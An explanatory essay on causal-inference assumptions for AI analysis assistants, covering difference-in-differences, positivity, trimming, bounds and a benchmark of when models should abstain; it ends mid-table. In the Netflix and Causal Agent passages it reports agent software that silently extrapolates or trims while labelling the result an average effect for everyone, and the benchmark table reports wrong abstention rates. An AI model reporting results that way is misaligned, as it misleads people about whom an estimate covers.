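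*MR-MAS* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes six language-model agents that automate a Mendelian randomisation study, from planning it and fetching the data to running the analysis and drafting the paper. In automatic mode, the user supplies only the research objective. The system screens for relevance by selecting variants strongly associated with the supposed cause and removing weak ones. It also offers methods designed to cope with pleiotropy. Wei and colleagues report consistent estimates across repeated runs and different models, but a variant with a direct effect on the disease would bias the estimate in every run.

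Pruller, Mockridge and Vousden (2025), in *Expectations for Mendelian randomization research in PLOS One*, counted just over 6,500 such studies published in 2024, of widely varying quality. *Addressing the credibility crisis in Mendelian randomization* warns that a paper with invalid instruments may be meaningless even if it is "technically flawless".

A statement that "the instrument is assumed to be valid" gives a doctor nothing to check. STROBE-MR, a reporting guideline for Mendelian randomisation, asks for assumptions in language specific to the study, and the same advice suits other instruments. For the hospitals, the assistant could write:

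> The estimate of −5 points (95% interval −12 to +2) applies to the roughly 40% of patients who would get the drug only at a hospital that favours it. It relies on the assumptions that these hospitals admit patients similar to those at other hospitals, improve survival only by giving the drug, and never withhold it from anyone the other hospitals would treat. If better nursing at the favouring hospitals saves 1 patient in 100, the estimate shrinks to −2.5 points, and if it saves 2, the estimate is zero.

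### Difference-in-differences and parallel trends

Suppose instead that the drug is new and only some hospitals adopt it. The assistant has each group's mortality for the year before adoption and the year after.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting hospitals | 15% | 12% | −3 points |
| Other hospitals | 13% | 12% | −1 point |
| Difference in changes | | | −2 points |

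Comparing the two groups in the later year would suggest that adoption had no effect. Comparing the adopting hospitals before and after adoption would suggest that it lowered mortality by 3 points. Difference-in-differences assumes that mortality at the adopting hospitals would have fallen by 1 point anyway, as it did at the other hospitals, and attributes the remaining 2 points to adoption. The estimand is the effect of adoption on all patients at the adopting hospitals, including those who never got the drug, so it differs from the effect of taking the drug.

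Write Y₁ for a patient's outcome in the year before adoption and Y₂ for the outcome in the year after. Let Y₁(0) and Y₂(0) be the outcomes without adoption, and let D be 1 for adopting hospitals and 0 for the others. Parallel trends means that

E[Y₂(0) | D = 1] − E[Y₁(0) | D = 1] = E[Y₂(0) | D = 0] − E[Y₁(0) | D = 0].

Nobody can observe what mortality at the adopting hospitals would have been had they not adopted the drug. The design also assumes no anticipation, meaning that adoption had no effect before it happened.

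Parallel trends can hold even if the adopting hospitals have frailer patients, as long as frailty adds the same number of points to their mortality in both years. The assumption fails if something else changes at the same time, for example if the adopting hospitals also hire more nurses. It also depends on whether changes are measured in points or percentages. The other hospitals' mortality fell by 1 point, or 7.7% of its starting level. The same fall in points would have taken the adopting hospitals to 14%, but the same percentage fall would have taken them to 13.8%, making the effect −1.8 points. The two estimates would differ more if the groups had started further apart. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) notes that trends that are parallel on one scale are generally not parallel on another, so the assistant should say which scale it used and why.

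### Why a flat pre-trend is weak evidence

Researchers usually defend parallel trends by showing that the groups' outcomes moved together before the policy. They plot the gap between the groups in each period, relative to a period just before the policy, and test whether the earlier gaps differ from zero. If none is statistically significant, they often treat the assumption as sound. An AI agent can easily produce this plot and test, and the agents in the APE project rely heavily on difference-in-differences.

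Trends can also be parallel before an event and diverge afterwards for unrelated reasons. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* repeats an example from Ariella Kahn-Lang and Kevin Lang. Boys and girls grow at similar rates until about 13, when their average heights diverge, but it would be wrong to attribute the difference to boys having bar mitzvahs at that age.

*Pretest with Caution* (Roth, 2022) shows that a test can also miss trends that were never parallel. Suppose the drug does nothing, but mortality at the adopting hospitals was already falling 1 percentage point a year faster than elsewhere. With 1,000 patients in each group each year and mortality around 13%, a test on one earlier year would detect the difference only about 8% of the time.

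With about 17,000 patients in each group each year, the test would detect the gap before adoption about half the time. The gap after adoption is the same size, and the analyst measures it equally precisely, so a useless drug would also appear to have a statistically significant effect about half the time, ten times as often as a 95% interval should allow. More years of earlier data would make a steady trend easier to detect, but not a change that began in the year of adoption.

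The bias can be worse among studies that pass the test, because both gaps are measured from the same baseline year. If mortality at the adopting hospitals is by chance unusually high that year, the earlier decline looks smaller and the later one looks larger. Studies that pass the test by luck therefore tend to exaggerate the effect. In the example with 17,000 patients, the average false effect is −1 point across all studies but about −1.2 among those that pass.

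Roth found 70 papers with event-study plots in three leading economics journals and could reanalyse 12. He simulated steady differences in trend that the usual test for pre-trends would detect only half the time. In the worst case, the resulting bias was larger than the paper's reported effect, and a 95% interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time. Counting only the simulations that passed the test made the bias worse in most of the papers, and could roughly double it for the first period after treatment. None of the 12 papers discussed how large a pre-trend its data could rule out.

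Roth studied only published papers, which may have been published partly because their pre-trends were not significant, and his main simulations used straight-line trends. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) also found, in newer simulations, that keeping only the analyses that pass a pre-trends test increases false positives.

Some statisticians have proposed reversing the test, so that the analyst assumes a large pre-trend and needs strong evidence to rule it out. A small dataset then no longer passes merely because it is small. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) keeps a preliminary test but adjusts the inference that follows. It assumes that if violations before the policy were below a chosen limit, those afterwards were no worse on average. This assumption is clearer than "the pre-trends look flat", but the data cannot confirm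 it either.

### Limiting how far trends could diverge

Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, replace the assumption of exactly parallel trends with a limit on how far from parallel they could be. They write the expected estimate β as the true effect τ plus the difference in trends δ, so that τ = β − δ. One of their limits says that, from one period to the next, δ can change after the policy by at most M̄ times its largest change before it:

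|δₜ₊₁ − δₜ| ≤ M̄ × (largest past change).

Suppose the yearly changes in mortality at the two groups of hospitals differed by up to 1 point before adoption. If the estimate is −2, and ignoring sampling error, the possible effects in the first year are as follows.

| M̄ | Largest violation allowed (points) | Possible effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 to −1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | −3 to −1 |
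| 2 | 2 | −4 to 0 |

The range of possible effects first includes zero at M̄ = 2, which Rambachan and Roth call the breakdown value. A reader who thinks the trends could have diverged by twice the largest past gap cannot rule out that adoption had no effect. The range widens for later years because the groups have more time to drift apart. If the estimate were still −2 in the second year, M̄ = 1 would already allow any effect from −4 to 0.

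Rambachan and Roth apply this method to France's July 2009 cut in value-added tax on sit-down restaurants, from 19.6% to 5.5%. The original study compared restaurants' profits with those of other service firms. The two groups had diverged significantly before the cut, so the study would have failed a conventional pre-trend test. Yet with M̄ = 1, the 95% interval for the effect on 2009 profits is about 7% to 36%, which excludes zero. The breakdown value is around 2. France was in a deep recession that year, so restaurants may have faced larger shocks than before the cut. Readers who know the industry can judge whether those shocks were twice as large. For the average effect over four years, the interval includes zero even at M̄ = 1.

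Limits based on past gaps suit sudden shocks. For slow changes, Rambachan and Roth limit how much the slope of the difference in trends can change between periods. If mortality at the adopting hospitals had been falling steadily by 1 extra point a year, continuing that trend would account for 1 of the 2 points and leave an effect of −1. Allowing the slope to change by half a point would give a range from −1.5 to −0.5.

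This choice can reverse a conclusion. One study examined how American laws requiring school districts to bargain with teachers' unions affected students' later employment. It estimated a negative effect for women, but their employment had already been trending downwards. When Rambachan and Roth allowed for that trend continuing in a straight line, the interval contained only positive effects.

Both kinds of limit assume that past violations are informative about later ones. In the bar mitzvah example, the past gap is about zero, so even a very large M̄ would allow almost no violation, and the boys' growth would still look like an effect of the ceremony. Past gaps can also mislead if hospitals changed their behaviour before the official adoption date. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) therefore limits anticipation and trend violations together.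 Kwon and Roth (2024), in *(Empirical) Bayes Approaches to Parallel Trends*, assign probabilities to possible violations instead of considering only the worst case. This can give a more informative answer if the analyst can defend the probabilities.

An assistant should therefore report the largest past gap and the breakdown value, and name any event that could have made the trends diverge when the policy began. With real data, it should use intervals that also allow for sampling error in the past gaps. For the adopting hospitals, leaving that error aside, it could write:

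> Adoption lowered mortality at the adopting hospitals by 2 points if their mortality would otherwise have fallen by 1 point, as it did at the other hospitals. Before adoption, the two groups' yearly changes differed by up to 1 point. Another gap of that size would mean adoption lowered mortality by 1 to 3 points, and a gap twice as large could account for the entire 2-point difference. The records do not show whether the adopting hospitals also hired more nurses that year.

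## Stating positivity and whom the estimate covers

When positivity fails, some kinds of patients had no chance of receiving one of the treatments, so an estimate that is correct for everyone else may not apply to them.

Suppose world A is true, so the drug lowers mortality by 5 points among the hospital's 2,000 patients. The hospital also admitted 200 patients with kidney failure. None of them received the drug, and 80 of them (40%) died. The records do not show how they would have fared with the drug. At best, it would have saved all 80, an effect of −40 points. At worst, it would have killed the other 120, an effect of +60 points. The average effect on all 2,200 patients therefore lies between

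(2,000 × −5 + 200 × −40) / 2,200 = −8.2 points and

(2,000 × −5 + 200 × 60) / 2,200 = +0.9 points.

This range does not account for sampling error and requires no assumptions about the 200. A simple comparison of all treated patients (10% died) with all untreated patients (19.2% died) gives a difference of −9.2 percentage points, which is outside the range.

### Structural violations and chance gaps

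If doctors never give the drug to patients with kidney failure, perhaps because damaged kidneys cannot clear it, the positivity violation is structural, or what Zivich and colleagues call deterministic. If doctors occasionally treat such patients but happened not to treat any of these 200, the gap is due to chance.

Structural violations often come from treatment guidelines. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* notes, for example, that patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke are generally ineligible for clot-dissolving drugs. A violation can be structural even if the probability of treatment is not exactly zero. Zivich and colleagues count penicillin for allergic patients as a structural violation, although hospitals sometimes give it to them by mistake.

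In another example from Zivich and colleagues, all 15 people with a certain combination of characteristics received the treatment. This could happen in a population where such people always receive it or in one where 1% do not, because a sample of 15 from the second population would include no untreated person 86% of the time. Similarly, if the hospital's doctors treated 1% of kidney-failure patients, there would be a 13% chance of finding no treated patient among 200. To tell whether the doctors never treat these patients or rarely do, the assistant has to ask them or check the prescribing guidelines.

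Whether a gap is structural or due to chance matters because more data can fill only a chance gap. A statistical model can also bridge a chance gap by using data from similar patients, if the model is correct. If the gap is structural, the assistant may need to change the question.

*The exposure potential restriction rule revisited* explains that the reason a patient could not be treated threatens positivity only if the analysis must adjust for that reason. For example, if the hospital had no stock of the drug on Sundays, and Sunday's patients were otherwise like everyone else, patients from other days could stand in for them. But kidney failure raises the risk of death, so the hospital's analysis must adjust for it.

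### Propensity scores and extreme weights

With one or two characteristics, an assistant can count the treated and untreated patients in each category. With 20, most combinations occur once or not at all. Analysts therefore summarise the characteristics in a propensity score, the probability of treatment given everything measured:

e(x) = P(A = 1 | X = x).

An overlap plot shows how the estimated propensity scores are distributed among treated and untreated patients. Scores close to 0 or 1, or a range of scores with patients from only one group, suggest that some patients have few or no counterparts in the other group.

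But the plot depends on the model that produces the scores. If the hospital's model left out kidney failure, the 200 patients would get scores of about 45%, like everyone else, and the plot would show perfect overlap. Software settings can also change the plot. Zivich and colleagues tried a random forest, a flexible machine-learning method, on their example. When each of the forest's final groups had to contain at least ten people, its scores resembled those of a simple regression. When the minimum was five, the forest could estimate a probability of exactly zero, which exposed the gap.

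Extreme scores make estimates from inverse probability weighting unstable, because the method counts each treated patient 1/e(x) times and each untreated patient 1/(1 − e(x)) times. Suppose a smaller hospital has 200 robust patients, 100 of whom got the drug, and 100 frail patients, only one of whom did. Each treated robust patient has a weight of 2, and the treated frail patient has a weight of 100, a third of the total. If 10 of the treated robust patients died, the estimated risk of death with the drug is 20/300, or 6.7%, if the treated frail patient survived, and 120/300, or 40%, if that patient died.

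The effective sample size measures this concentration of weight:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 300² / (100 × 2² + 100²) ≈ 8.7.

The 101 treated patients provide about as much information as nine equally weighted ones.

The confidence interval may not reveal the problem. Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, warn that standard methods tend to "fail silently" when the effective sample size is small. If the frail patient survived, a standard calculation would give an interval of about 1% to 13%. But if 30% of frail patients and 10% of robust ones die on the drug, the true risk is 16.7%. Because the frail patient has a 70% chance of surviving, a narrow interval that misses the true risk, like this one, would be the usual result.

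### Why more covariates make positivity harder to satisfy

An assistant can make unconfoundedness more plausible by adjusting for more variables, but each added variable may also make treatment easier to predict. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows how severe this trade-off can be.

Small differences between treated and untreated patients can combine to weaken overlap. Suppose doctors treat half of all patients, and a characteristic is present in 60% of treated patients and 40% of untreated ones. Adjusting for it alone gives scores of 40% or 60%, which is good overlap. If there are 20 such characteristics, unrelated to one another within each group, adjusting for all of them gives a patient with 15 a score of 98%, and about 44% of patients have scores below 10% or above 90%.

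Many estimation methods require strict overlap, meaning that every score lies between some limit η and 1 − η. D'Amour and colleagues prove that under strict overlap, no method can predict treatment with accuracy above 1 − η. They also show that if the best possible prediction has accuracy c, the share of patients with scores between η and 1 − η is at most (1 − c)/η. If an algorithm could predict the hospital's prescriptions with 97% accuracy, at most 30% of patients (0.03/0.1) would have scores between 10% and 90%.

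The groups must also become more alike as the number of covariates grows. With half the patients treated, η = 0.1 and p unrelated covariates, the average difference between the groups' means is at most 2.67/√p standard deviations, or 0.27 for 100 covariates and 0.08 for 1,000. The limit is looser if the covariates are strongly correlated.

An assistant should therefore not adjust for variables that affect treatment but have no other connection with survival, such as valid instruments. Adjusting for them worsens overlap without reducing confounding. *The exposure potential restriction rule revisited* reports that adjusting for an instrument can even increase bias when some confounding remains.

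### What each remedy estimates

Trimming drops patients with extreme scores. A common rule of thumb, given in a Python package's documentation (*Trimming*), is to drop anyone with a score below 0.1 or above 0.9. D'Amour and colleagues point out that trimming generally changes the estimand unless the treatment has the same effect on everyone. Analysts can also exclude patients through eligibility criteria set in advance, as in the trial-like designs that Kapoor, Hansford and colleagues (2026) describe in *Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline*.

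Overlap weights avoid a sharp cut-off. Each treated patient gets a weight of 1 − e(x) and each untreated patient a weight of e(x), so patients count most when their chance of treatment was close to 50%. Kidney-failure patients have e(x) = 0, so they get no weight.

A third approach keeps all 2,200 patients and uses a model to extrapolate. A linear regression that adjusts for kidney failure would give an estimate of −5 points with a reported sample size of 2,200, although the 200 provide no information about the drug's effect. The regression assumes that the drug would lower their risk by 5 points too. Other common models make different assumptions and fit the data equally well.

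| Approach | Whom the number covers | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Trimming or overlap weights | 2,000 patients without kidney failure | −5.0 |
| Model with the same reduction in points for everyone | All 2,200 | −5.0 |
| Model with the same odds ratio for everyone | All 2,200 | −5.5 |
| Model with the same risk ratio for everyone | All 2,200 | −5.8 |
| Giving the drug to everyone except kidney-failure patients | All 2,200 | −4.5 |
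| No assumption about kidney-failure patients | All 2,200 | −8.2 to +0.9 |

The −4.5 comes from changing the treatment rule, an option Zivich and colleagues describe. It compares treating every patient without kidney failure to treating nobody, so it requires no guess about how the 200 patients with kidney failure would respond. If doctors would never give those patients the drug anyway, this is probably the figure the hospital needs.

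Trimming and overlap weights agree here only because the 2,000 patients all had the same chance of treatment. Suppose another hospital has 1,000 younger patients, half of them treated, and 1,000 older ones, 5% of them treated. The drug saves 2 in 100 younger patients and 8 in 100 older ones. The average effect is −5 percentage points for all patients, −3.0 with overlap weights, and −2 after trimming at 0.1, which removes the older patients. All three numbers are correct, but the last would badly mislead a hospital deciding whether to treat its older patients.

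Ma and colleagues propose keeping the original estimand and dividing it into a part with overlap and a part without. For the 2,200 patients, the first part contributes −4.5 points and the second contributes between −3.6 and +5.5. Ma and colleagues estimate the first part in the usual way. For the second, they limit how sharply outcomes can differ between similar patients, then relax the limit until the conclusion changes.

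At the hospital, the average effect would reach zero only if 90% of kidney-failure patients died on the drug, compared with 10% of other treated patients. That gap is 80 points, whereas the gap without the drug is 25 points (40% against 15%). A doctor can judge whether the drug is dangerous enough in kidney failure to widen the gap that much.

### Software that changes the question

*A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* describes a Netflix case study that suggests how much these choices can matter when an AI agent makes them. The company wanted to know whether using a new type of entertainment made members more likely to keep subscribing. Given only the analysis plan, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran a linear regression and returned a polished report. When the same model used Netflix's oci-agent software, which trims scores outside 0.1 to 0.9, its estimate was only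 25% as large as the first.

The vast majority of members had a tiny estimated chance of using the new offering, so the regression extrapolated for most of them. The true effect is unknown and the two estimates cover different people, so the gap between the estimates does not prove the regression wrong. Netflix does not report whether Claude's first report mentioned the poor overlap.

Oci-agent requires its reviewing component, the critic, to tell the reader that a trimmed estimate covers only the "overlap" population. The critic can also refuse to certify an estimate, as it did in 19 of 20 replications of a test on job-training data where the trainees and one comparison group overlapped very poorly.

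Causal Agent, a package that chooses and runs causal methods automatically, has weaker safeguards. Its *Method Selection Decision Tree* classifies overlap as "good" if at least 10% of patients have scores in the range shared by both groups, although elsewhere on the same page the threshold is more than 80%. The hospital's figure would be 91%, so the software would not warn about kidney failure.

Its source code for choosing propensity-score settings has a placeholder where a language model would be called. The placeholder always returns a 5% trim and the label "ATE", for average treatment effect. The weighting code then removes patients with scores below the 5th or above the 95th percentile, typically about a tenth of the sample, even if overlap is excellent. The label remains "ATE" after this trimming. The code prints the number of patients removed, but the result it returns contains only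 the threshold, not the number or any description of those patients.

The same code could also fail to exclude the 200 patients with kidney failure. If kidney failure were the only adjustment variable, they would tie for the lowest score, and the percentile rule would keep them all. The source code for estimating the scores raises any score below 0.01 to 0.01, so the calculation would run without an error. The result would be about −7.3 points, which is correct only if kidney-failure patients on the drug would die at the same 10% rate as other treated patients.

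This code shows what the software can do, but not what any user has received. No published test appears to measure how often AI agents change the population or extrapolate without telling the reader. *CausalDS* grades agents on declining to answer, but its criterion is whether the causal diagram identifies the effect. A diagram does not show whether any kidney-failure patient got the drug.

Exclusions are easy to record. The R software documented in r-causal's *ps trim* stores the trimming method and a list of the patients removed. An assistant could use that list to describe the excluded patients.

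### What to report

The assistant should report how many patients the estimate excludes, who they are, why it excludes them, and to whom the number applies. If the hospital's doctors confirm that they never give the drug in kidney failure, it could write:

> The drug lowered mortality by an estimated 5 percentage points among the 2,000 patients without kidney failure. This estimate excludes 200 patients with kidney failure (9% of the total), 40% of whom died. Doctors here never give them the drug, so we cannot tell from these records whether it would help or harm them.

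When an assistant trims by propensity score, it should describe the excluded patients by characteristics a doctor would recognise. A doctor cannot tell from "We excluded 310 patients with scores below 0.1" which patients the result leaves out. The assistant could instead write, "We excluded 310 patients, mostly over 85 and with heart failure, of whom four received the drug." If the assistant extrapolates instead of trimming, it should give the number of patients without a counterpart, state what it assumed about them, such as an equal reduction in points, and show how the estimate changes under another model.

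## Bounds, total uncertainty and declining to estimate

When readers doubt the assumption behind an estimate, an assistant can report a range that doesn't depend on that assumption, or decline to give an estimate. To choose well, the assistant has to know how much of the uncertainty comes from the assumption.

### Three sources of uncertainty

The hospital's estimate of −5 points is uncertain because the 2,000 patients are a sample, because the assistant could have analysed their data differently, and because nobody knows how the treated patients would have fared without the drug. The 95% confidence interval, −7.9 to −2.1, reflects only the first source of uncertainty, and comparing several defensible analyses would show only the second.

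Only a new kind of data or another assumption can reduce uncertainty about identification. Charles Manski (2020) argues in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* that identification is often a bigger problem than sampling error. It is by far the bigger problem at the hospital.

### Bounds without assumptions about treatment

In 1990, Manski worked out what data can establish about an average effect when the analyst assumes nothing about who got treated. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) gives the derivation for a yes-or-no treatment and outcome. It starts by splitting the risk of death if everyone got the drug:

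P(Y(1) = 1) = P(Y = 1 | A = 1) P(A = 1) + P(Y(1) = 1 | A = 0) P(A = 0)

= 0.10 × 0.5 + (unknown) × 0.5.

The risk that the untreated patients would have faced on the drug is unknown, but it must lie between 0% and 100%, so the overall risk of death with the drug lies between 5% and 55%. By the same reasoning, the risk of death without the drug lies between 7.5% and 57.5%. The average effect is therefore between 5 − 57.5 = −52.5 points and 55 − 7.5 = +47.5 points.

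Counting patients gives the same answer. At best, the drug saved all 900 treated patients who survived and would have saved all 150 untreated patients who died, which is 1,050 of the 2,000, or 52.5%. At worst, it killed the 100 treated patients who died and would have killed the 850 untreated patients who survived, which is 950, or 47.5%. Every patient belongs to exactly one of these two groups, so the range is always 100 points wide. It also always includes zero, as *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) notes, because the drug may have made no difference to any patient's survival.

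The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that even this range is half as wide as the one before seeing any data, −100 to +100. Splitting the patients into subgroups doesn't help much. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026) calculates such bounds for hospital mortality given each patient's characteristics, but each of those ranges is also 100 points wide. These bounds are usually called "no-assumption bounds", which is a slight exaggeration because they still require consistency.

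Sampling error adds less than 2 points to each end of the hospital's 100-point range. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) uses a method by Guido Imbens and Manski that extends each end of a range by a margin for sampling error. Applied to the hospital, the method gives a range from about −54.3 to +49.3.

### What each assumption buys

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each one narrows the bounds. The hospital results below do not account for sampling error.

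| Assumption | Possible average effect (points) |
|---|---|
| None | −52.5 to +47.5 |
| Doctors always gave each patient the better option | −45 to +42.5 |
| The drug never kills a patient who would otherwise have lived | −52.5 to 0 |
| Treated patients were at no higher underlying risk than untreated ones | −5 to +47.5 |
| Both of the previous two | −5 to 0 |
| Unconfoundedness | −5 |

*Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) calls the no-harm assumption monotone treatment response. The assumption rules out every positive effect, which here means a harmful one, but does not change the largest possible benefit.

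The assumption about underlying risk, called monotone treatment selection, is here that the treated patients would have died no more often than the untreated ones if both groups had received the same treatment. So at most 15% of the treated patients would have died without the drug, and at least 10% of the untreated patients would have died with it. The drug therefore cannot have saved more than 5 patients in 100.

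Together, the two assumptions give a range from −5 to 0, with world A at one end and world B at the other. The reader no longer has to decide which world is true, and a doctor can judge both assumptions. A doctor who knows that the ward withheld the drug from frail patients will probably accept the assumption about risk. If a doctor has seen a fatal reaction to the drug, they will reject the no-harm assumption, but a small violation widens the range only slightly. If the drug kills at most 1 patient in 100, the range becomes −5 to +1.

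A strong assumption doesn't always narrow the range much. If doctors had known each patient's two outcomes and always chosen the better one, the range would still be 87.5 points wide.

An instrument narrows the range less than its single estimate suggests. Return to the hospitals that favour the drug and those that use it sparingly, and suppose the deaths divide as they would in world A:

| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
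|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring hospitals | 700 | 70 | 300 | 45 |
| Sparing hospitals | 300 | 30 | 700 | 105 |

At the favouring hospitals, the risk of death if everyone got the drug is between 7% and 37%, depending on how the 300 untreated patients would have fared with it. At the sparing hospitals, it is between 3% and 73%. If the two kinds of hospital admit similar patients and differ only in their use of the drug, the true risk must lie in both ranges, so it is between 7% and 37%. The same reasoning puts the risk without the drug between 10.5% and 40.5%. The average effect of the drug on all patients is therefore between −33.5 and +26.5 percentage points. *Post-Selection Inference for Partially Identified Parameters* (2024) sets out this method. The earlier estimate of −5 applied only to the compliers, the 40% of patients who would get the drug only at a favouring hospital.

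Adding the no-harm assumption narrows the range to between −33.5 and −2, which excludes zero. The −2 is the difference in death rates between the two kinds of hospital. That difference has a margin of error of almost 3 points, so sampling error alone could explain it.

### Probabilistic bias analysis

Bounds treat every value in the range alike. An analyst who thinks some values are more likely than others can use probabilistic bias analysis. The analyst assigns probabilities to the possible values of the unknown quantities, then repeatedly draws a set of values, uses it to correct the estimate and adds random sampling error. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an interval that accounts for both sampling error and uncertainty about the bias.

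Suppose frailty adds 25 points to the risk of death, as in world B. Let g be the share of untreated patients who are frail minus the share of treated patients who are. The corrected effect in points is then

τ = −5 + 25g.

In world A, g is 0 and the effect is −5. In world B, g is 0.2 and the effect is 0. If the analyst gives g a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the result depends on the mean the analyst chooses.

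| Best guess for the frailty gap | Corrected estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | −5.0 | −8.8 to −1.2 |
| 10 points | −2.5 | −6.3 to 1.3 |
| 20 points | 0 | −3.8 to 3.8 |

The hospital's records contain nothing about frailty, so they can't be used to choose between the rows. More patients wouldn't help much, because even with an unlimited number, the interval in each row would still be 4.9 points wide. All of that width would come from the analyst's prior, the probabilities chosen in advance. Spreading the probability evenly isn't neutral, because the estimate depends on the range chosen. An even spread over gaps from 0 to 20 points centres the estimate on −2.5, while one from −20 to 20 centres it on −5.

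The method works best when outside knowledge confines the unknowns to a narrow range. Such knowledge existed for the Dar es Salaam data in *Malaria Incidence Rates from Time Series of 2-Wave Panel Surveys*, which combines sampling variability and a small degree of under-identification in a single interval. An assistant using the method should say where its prior came from, such as a study of frailty in similar wards, and show the result under at least one other prior that a doctor might hold.

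### Why a learned score cannot replace an assumption

Neural networks can now produce bounds directly from a dataset. Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, trained one on simulated worlds. For a table like the hospital's, a world is defined by the shares of eight kinds of patient, because each patient either got the drug or didn't, and would either die regardless, survive regardless, survive only with the drug, or survive only without it. Bellot and Dhir drew their training worlds so that every mixture of these kinds was possible, including mixtures with hidden confounding.

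Given a dataset, the network returns a probability distribution over possible answers. Bellot and Dhir prove that as the data grow, this distribution approaches the prior restricted to the worlds that fit the data. The distribution's edges become the bounds, but its shape between them comes entirely from the choice of training worlds, so treating its peak as the best estimate would mean relying on the prior.

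The experiments, which covered only systems of two yes-or-no variables, also show that extra data narrows the interval only slightly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average width fell by about 10%, from 0.70 with 10 observations to 0.63 with 400. Ordinary sampling error would have fallen by 84%. The network's main advantage is speed. With 400 observations, it took about 25 milliseconds, while an older method took 1.5 seconds to reach the same width.

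*Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (Talupula and Sharma, 2026) presents a network for industrial time series, such as factory sensor readings, that estimates both an effect and the probability that the effect is identifiable. It learned to estimate that probability from simulated examples labelled with the right answer. One risk is that an assistant will report such a score instead of an assumption, as in "identifiability 90%, effect −5 points".

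This score would be worthless to the hospital. Worlds A and B produce the same table, so any score calculated from the table is the same in both. A well-trained network would return the share of training worlds with this table that resembled world A, which could be 90% or 10% depending on the training set. The hospital has no reason to think that its doctors were drawn from that training set.

A learned score may pick up real warning signs in time series, which contain more patterns than a single table. In Talupula and Sharma's tests, the network separated absent effects from real ones almost perfectly. They could not check its results on data from a paper mill because nobody knows the true causal structure there. They call its reliability outputs "learned heuristics, not formal guarantees". A low score can be a reason to look harder, but an assumption may be false even when the score is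 high.

### The dispute over what to report

Manski calls exact predictions and estimates "incredible certitude" when they rest on strong assumptions with little support. One of his examples is the Congressional Budget Office, which predicts how proposed American laws will affect the federal budget. In 2010, it predicted, without giving a range, that the Affordable Care Act and a companion law would cut deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Manski suggests that it publish a low and a high figure for each law. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) finds the same false certainty in American arguments about climate change.

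Manski's case is partly practical. Experts can often agree on what follows from weak assumptions, whereas strong assumptions lead researchers to contradictory conclusions, each stated with full confidence. Policymakers who think they know the answer also see no reason to fund research that might find it. He criticises researchers who keep their certainty by switching to an easier question that nobody asked. An assistant does this if a hospital asks about all its patients and it reports the effect on compliers or on a trimmed sample.

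The objection is that wide bounds are useless to anyone who has to act. Manski recalls the econometrician Jerry Hausman telling him in 1988 that clients need a single number and cannot be given a bound. *A First Course in Causal Inference* likewise says that no-assumption bounds are often uninteresting in practice because they include zero. On this view, an assistant helps the hospital more by reporting −5 points and stating the assumption behind it, which a doctor can accept or reject.

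Manski replies that the hospital can use decision theory to make a reasonable choice from a range. With bounds of −52.5 to +47.5, treating nobody could lead to up to 52.5 more deaths per 100 patients than treating everyone, and treating everyone could lead to up to 47.5 more than treating nobody. If the hospital wants to limit the harm from choosing wrongly, it could treat a random 52.5% of patients, which would lead to at most about 25 more deaths per 100 than the better of those two policies. Few hospitals would adopt that permanently, so the critics are right about bounds this wide. But treating patients at random is also an experiment, and its results would soon narrow the range.

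The critics' case is much weaker against the range from −5 to 0. The hospital learns from it that the drug does not raise mortality on average and saves at most 5 patients in 100, given two assumptions that a doctor can check against experience. The single estimate of −5 is one end of that range, so reporting it alone would give the hospital only the most favourable case. Manski recommends starting with credible assumptions and then showing what stronger ones add, an approach that allows reporting the single estimate too.

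A third view, argued by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, is that language models should never decide whether one variable causes another, even indirectly by supplying prior knowledge to an algorithm. Models could still guide an algorithm's search through possible causal diagrams, but the final diagram would be chosen by statistical score. The paper reports that models' causal judgements change with word order and irrelevant detail, and that some published successes came from prompts that contained the answer.

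Their argument is about discovering causal structure, and it applies only partly to estimating effects. No statistical score can show whether the hospital's doctors withheld the drug from frail patients, so somebody has to judge that using knowledge from outside the data. In a sensible version for the hospital, the assistant would propose assumptions and calculate how much each one narrows the range of possible effects, and a doctor would decide which to accept.

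### Whether models know when to abstain

*CausalDS* tests whether AI models recognise that a question has no answer. Each test scene starts from a hidden, randomly generated causal model. A language model turns the causal model's diagram into a story about a subject such as farming or health, and the causal model generates a dataset to go with it. The agent reads the story, analyses the data with code and submits an answer. Because the researchers know the true structure, a program can grade every answer, including "not identifiable".

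Cases where the effect can't be identified have to be made deliberately, because 99.6% of the effects were identifiable in the published studies and benchmarks that the researchers used as a guide to realistic questions. Training on published research therefore gives a model very few examples of someone rightly declining to answer.

Twelve models each took two exams three times, a realistic one of 100 tasks and a hard one of 200. In the table, "ordinary questions" have discrete answers, such as yes or no, and should not be declined. "Abstention decisions" include every question the model should have declined and any others it did decline.

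| Model | Ordinary questions right, realistic exam | Abstention decisions right, realistic exam | Abstention decisions right, hard exam | Wrongly abstained, hard exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 95.8% | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.9% | 72.5% | 72.7% | 16.8% |
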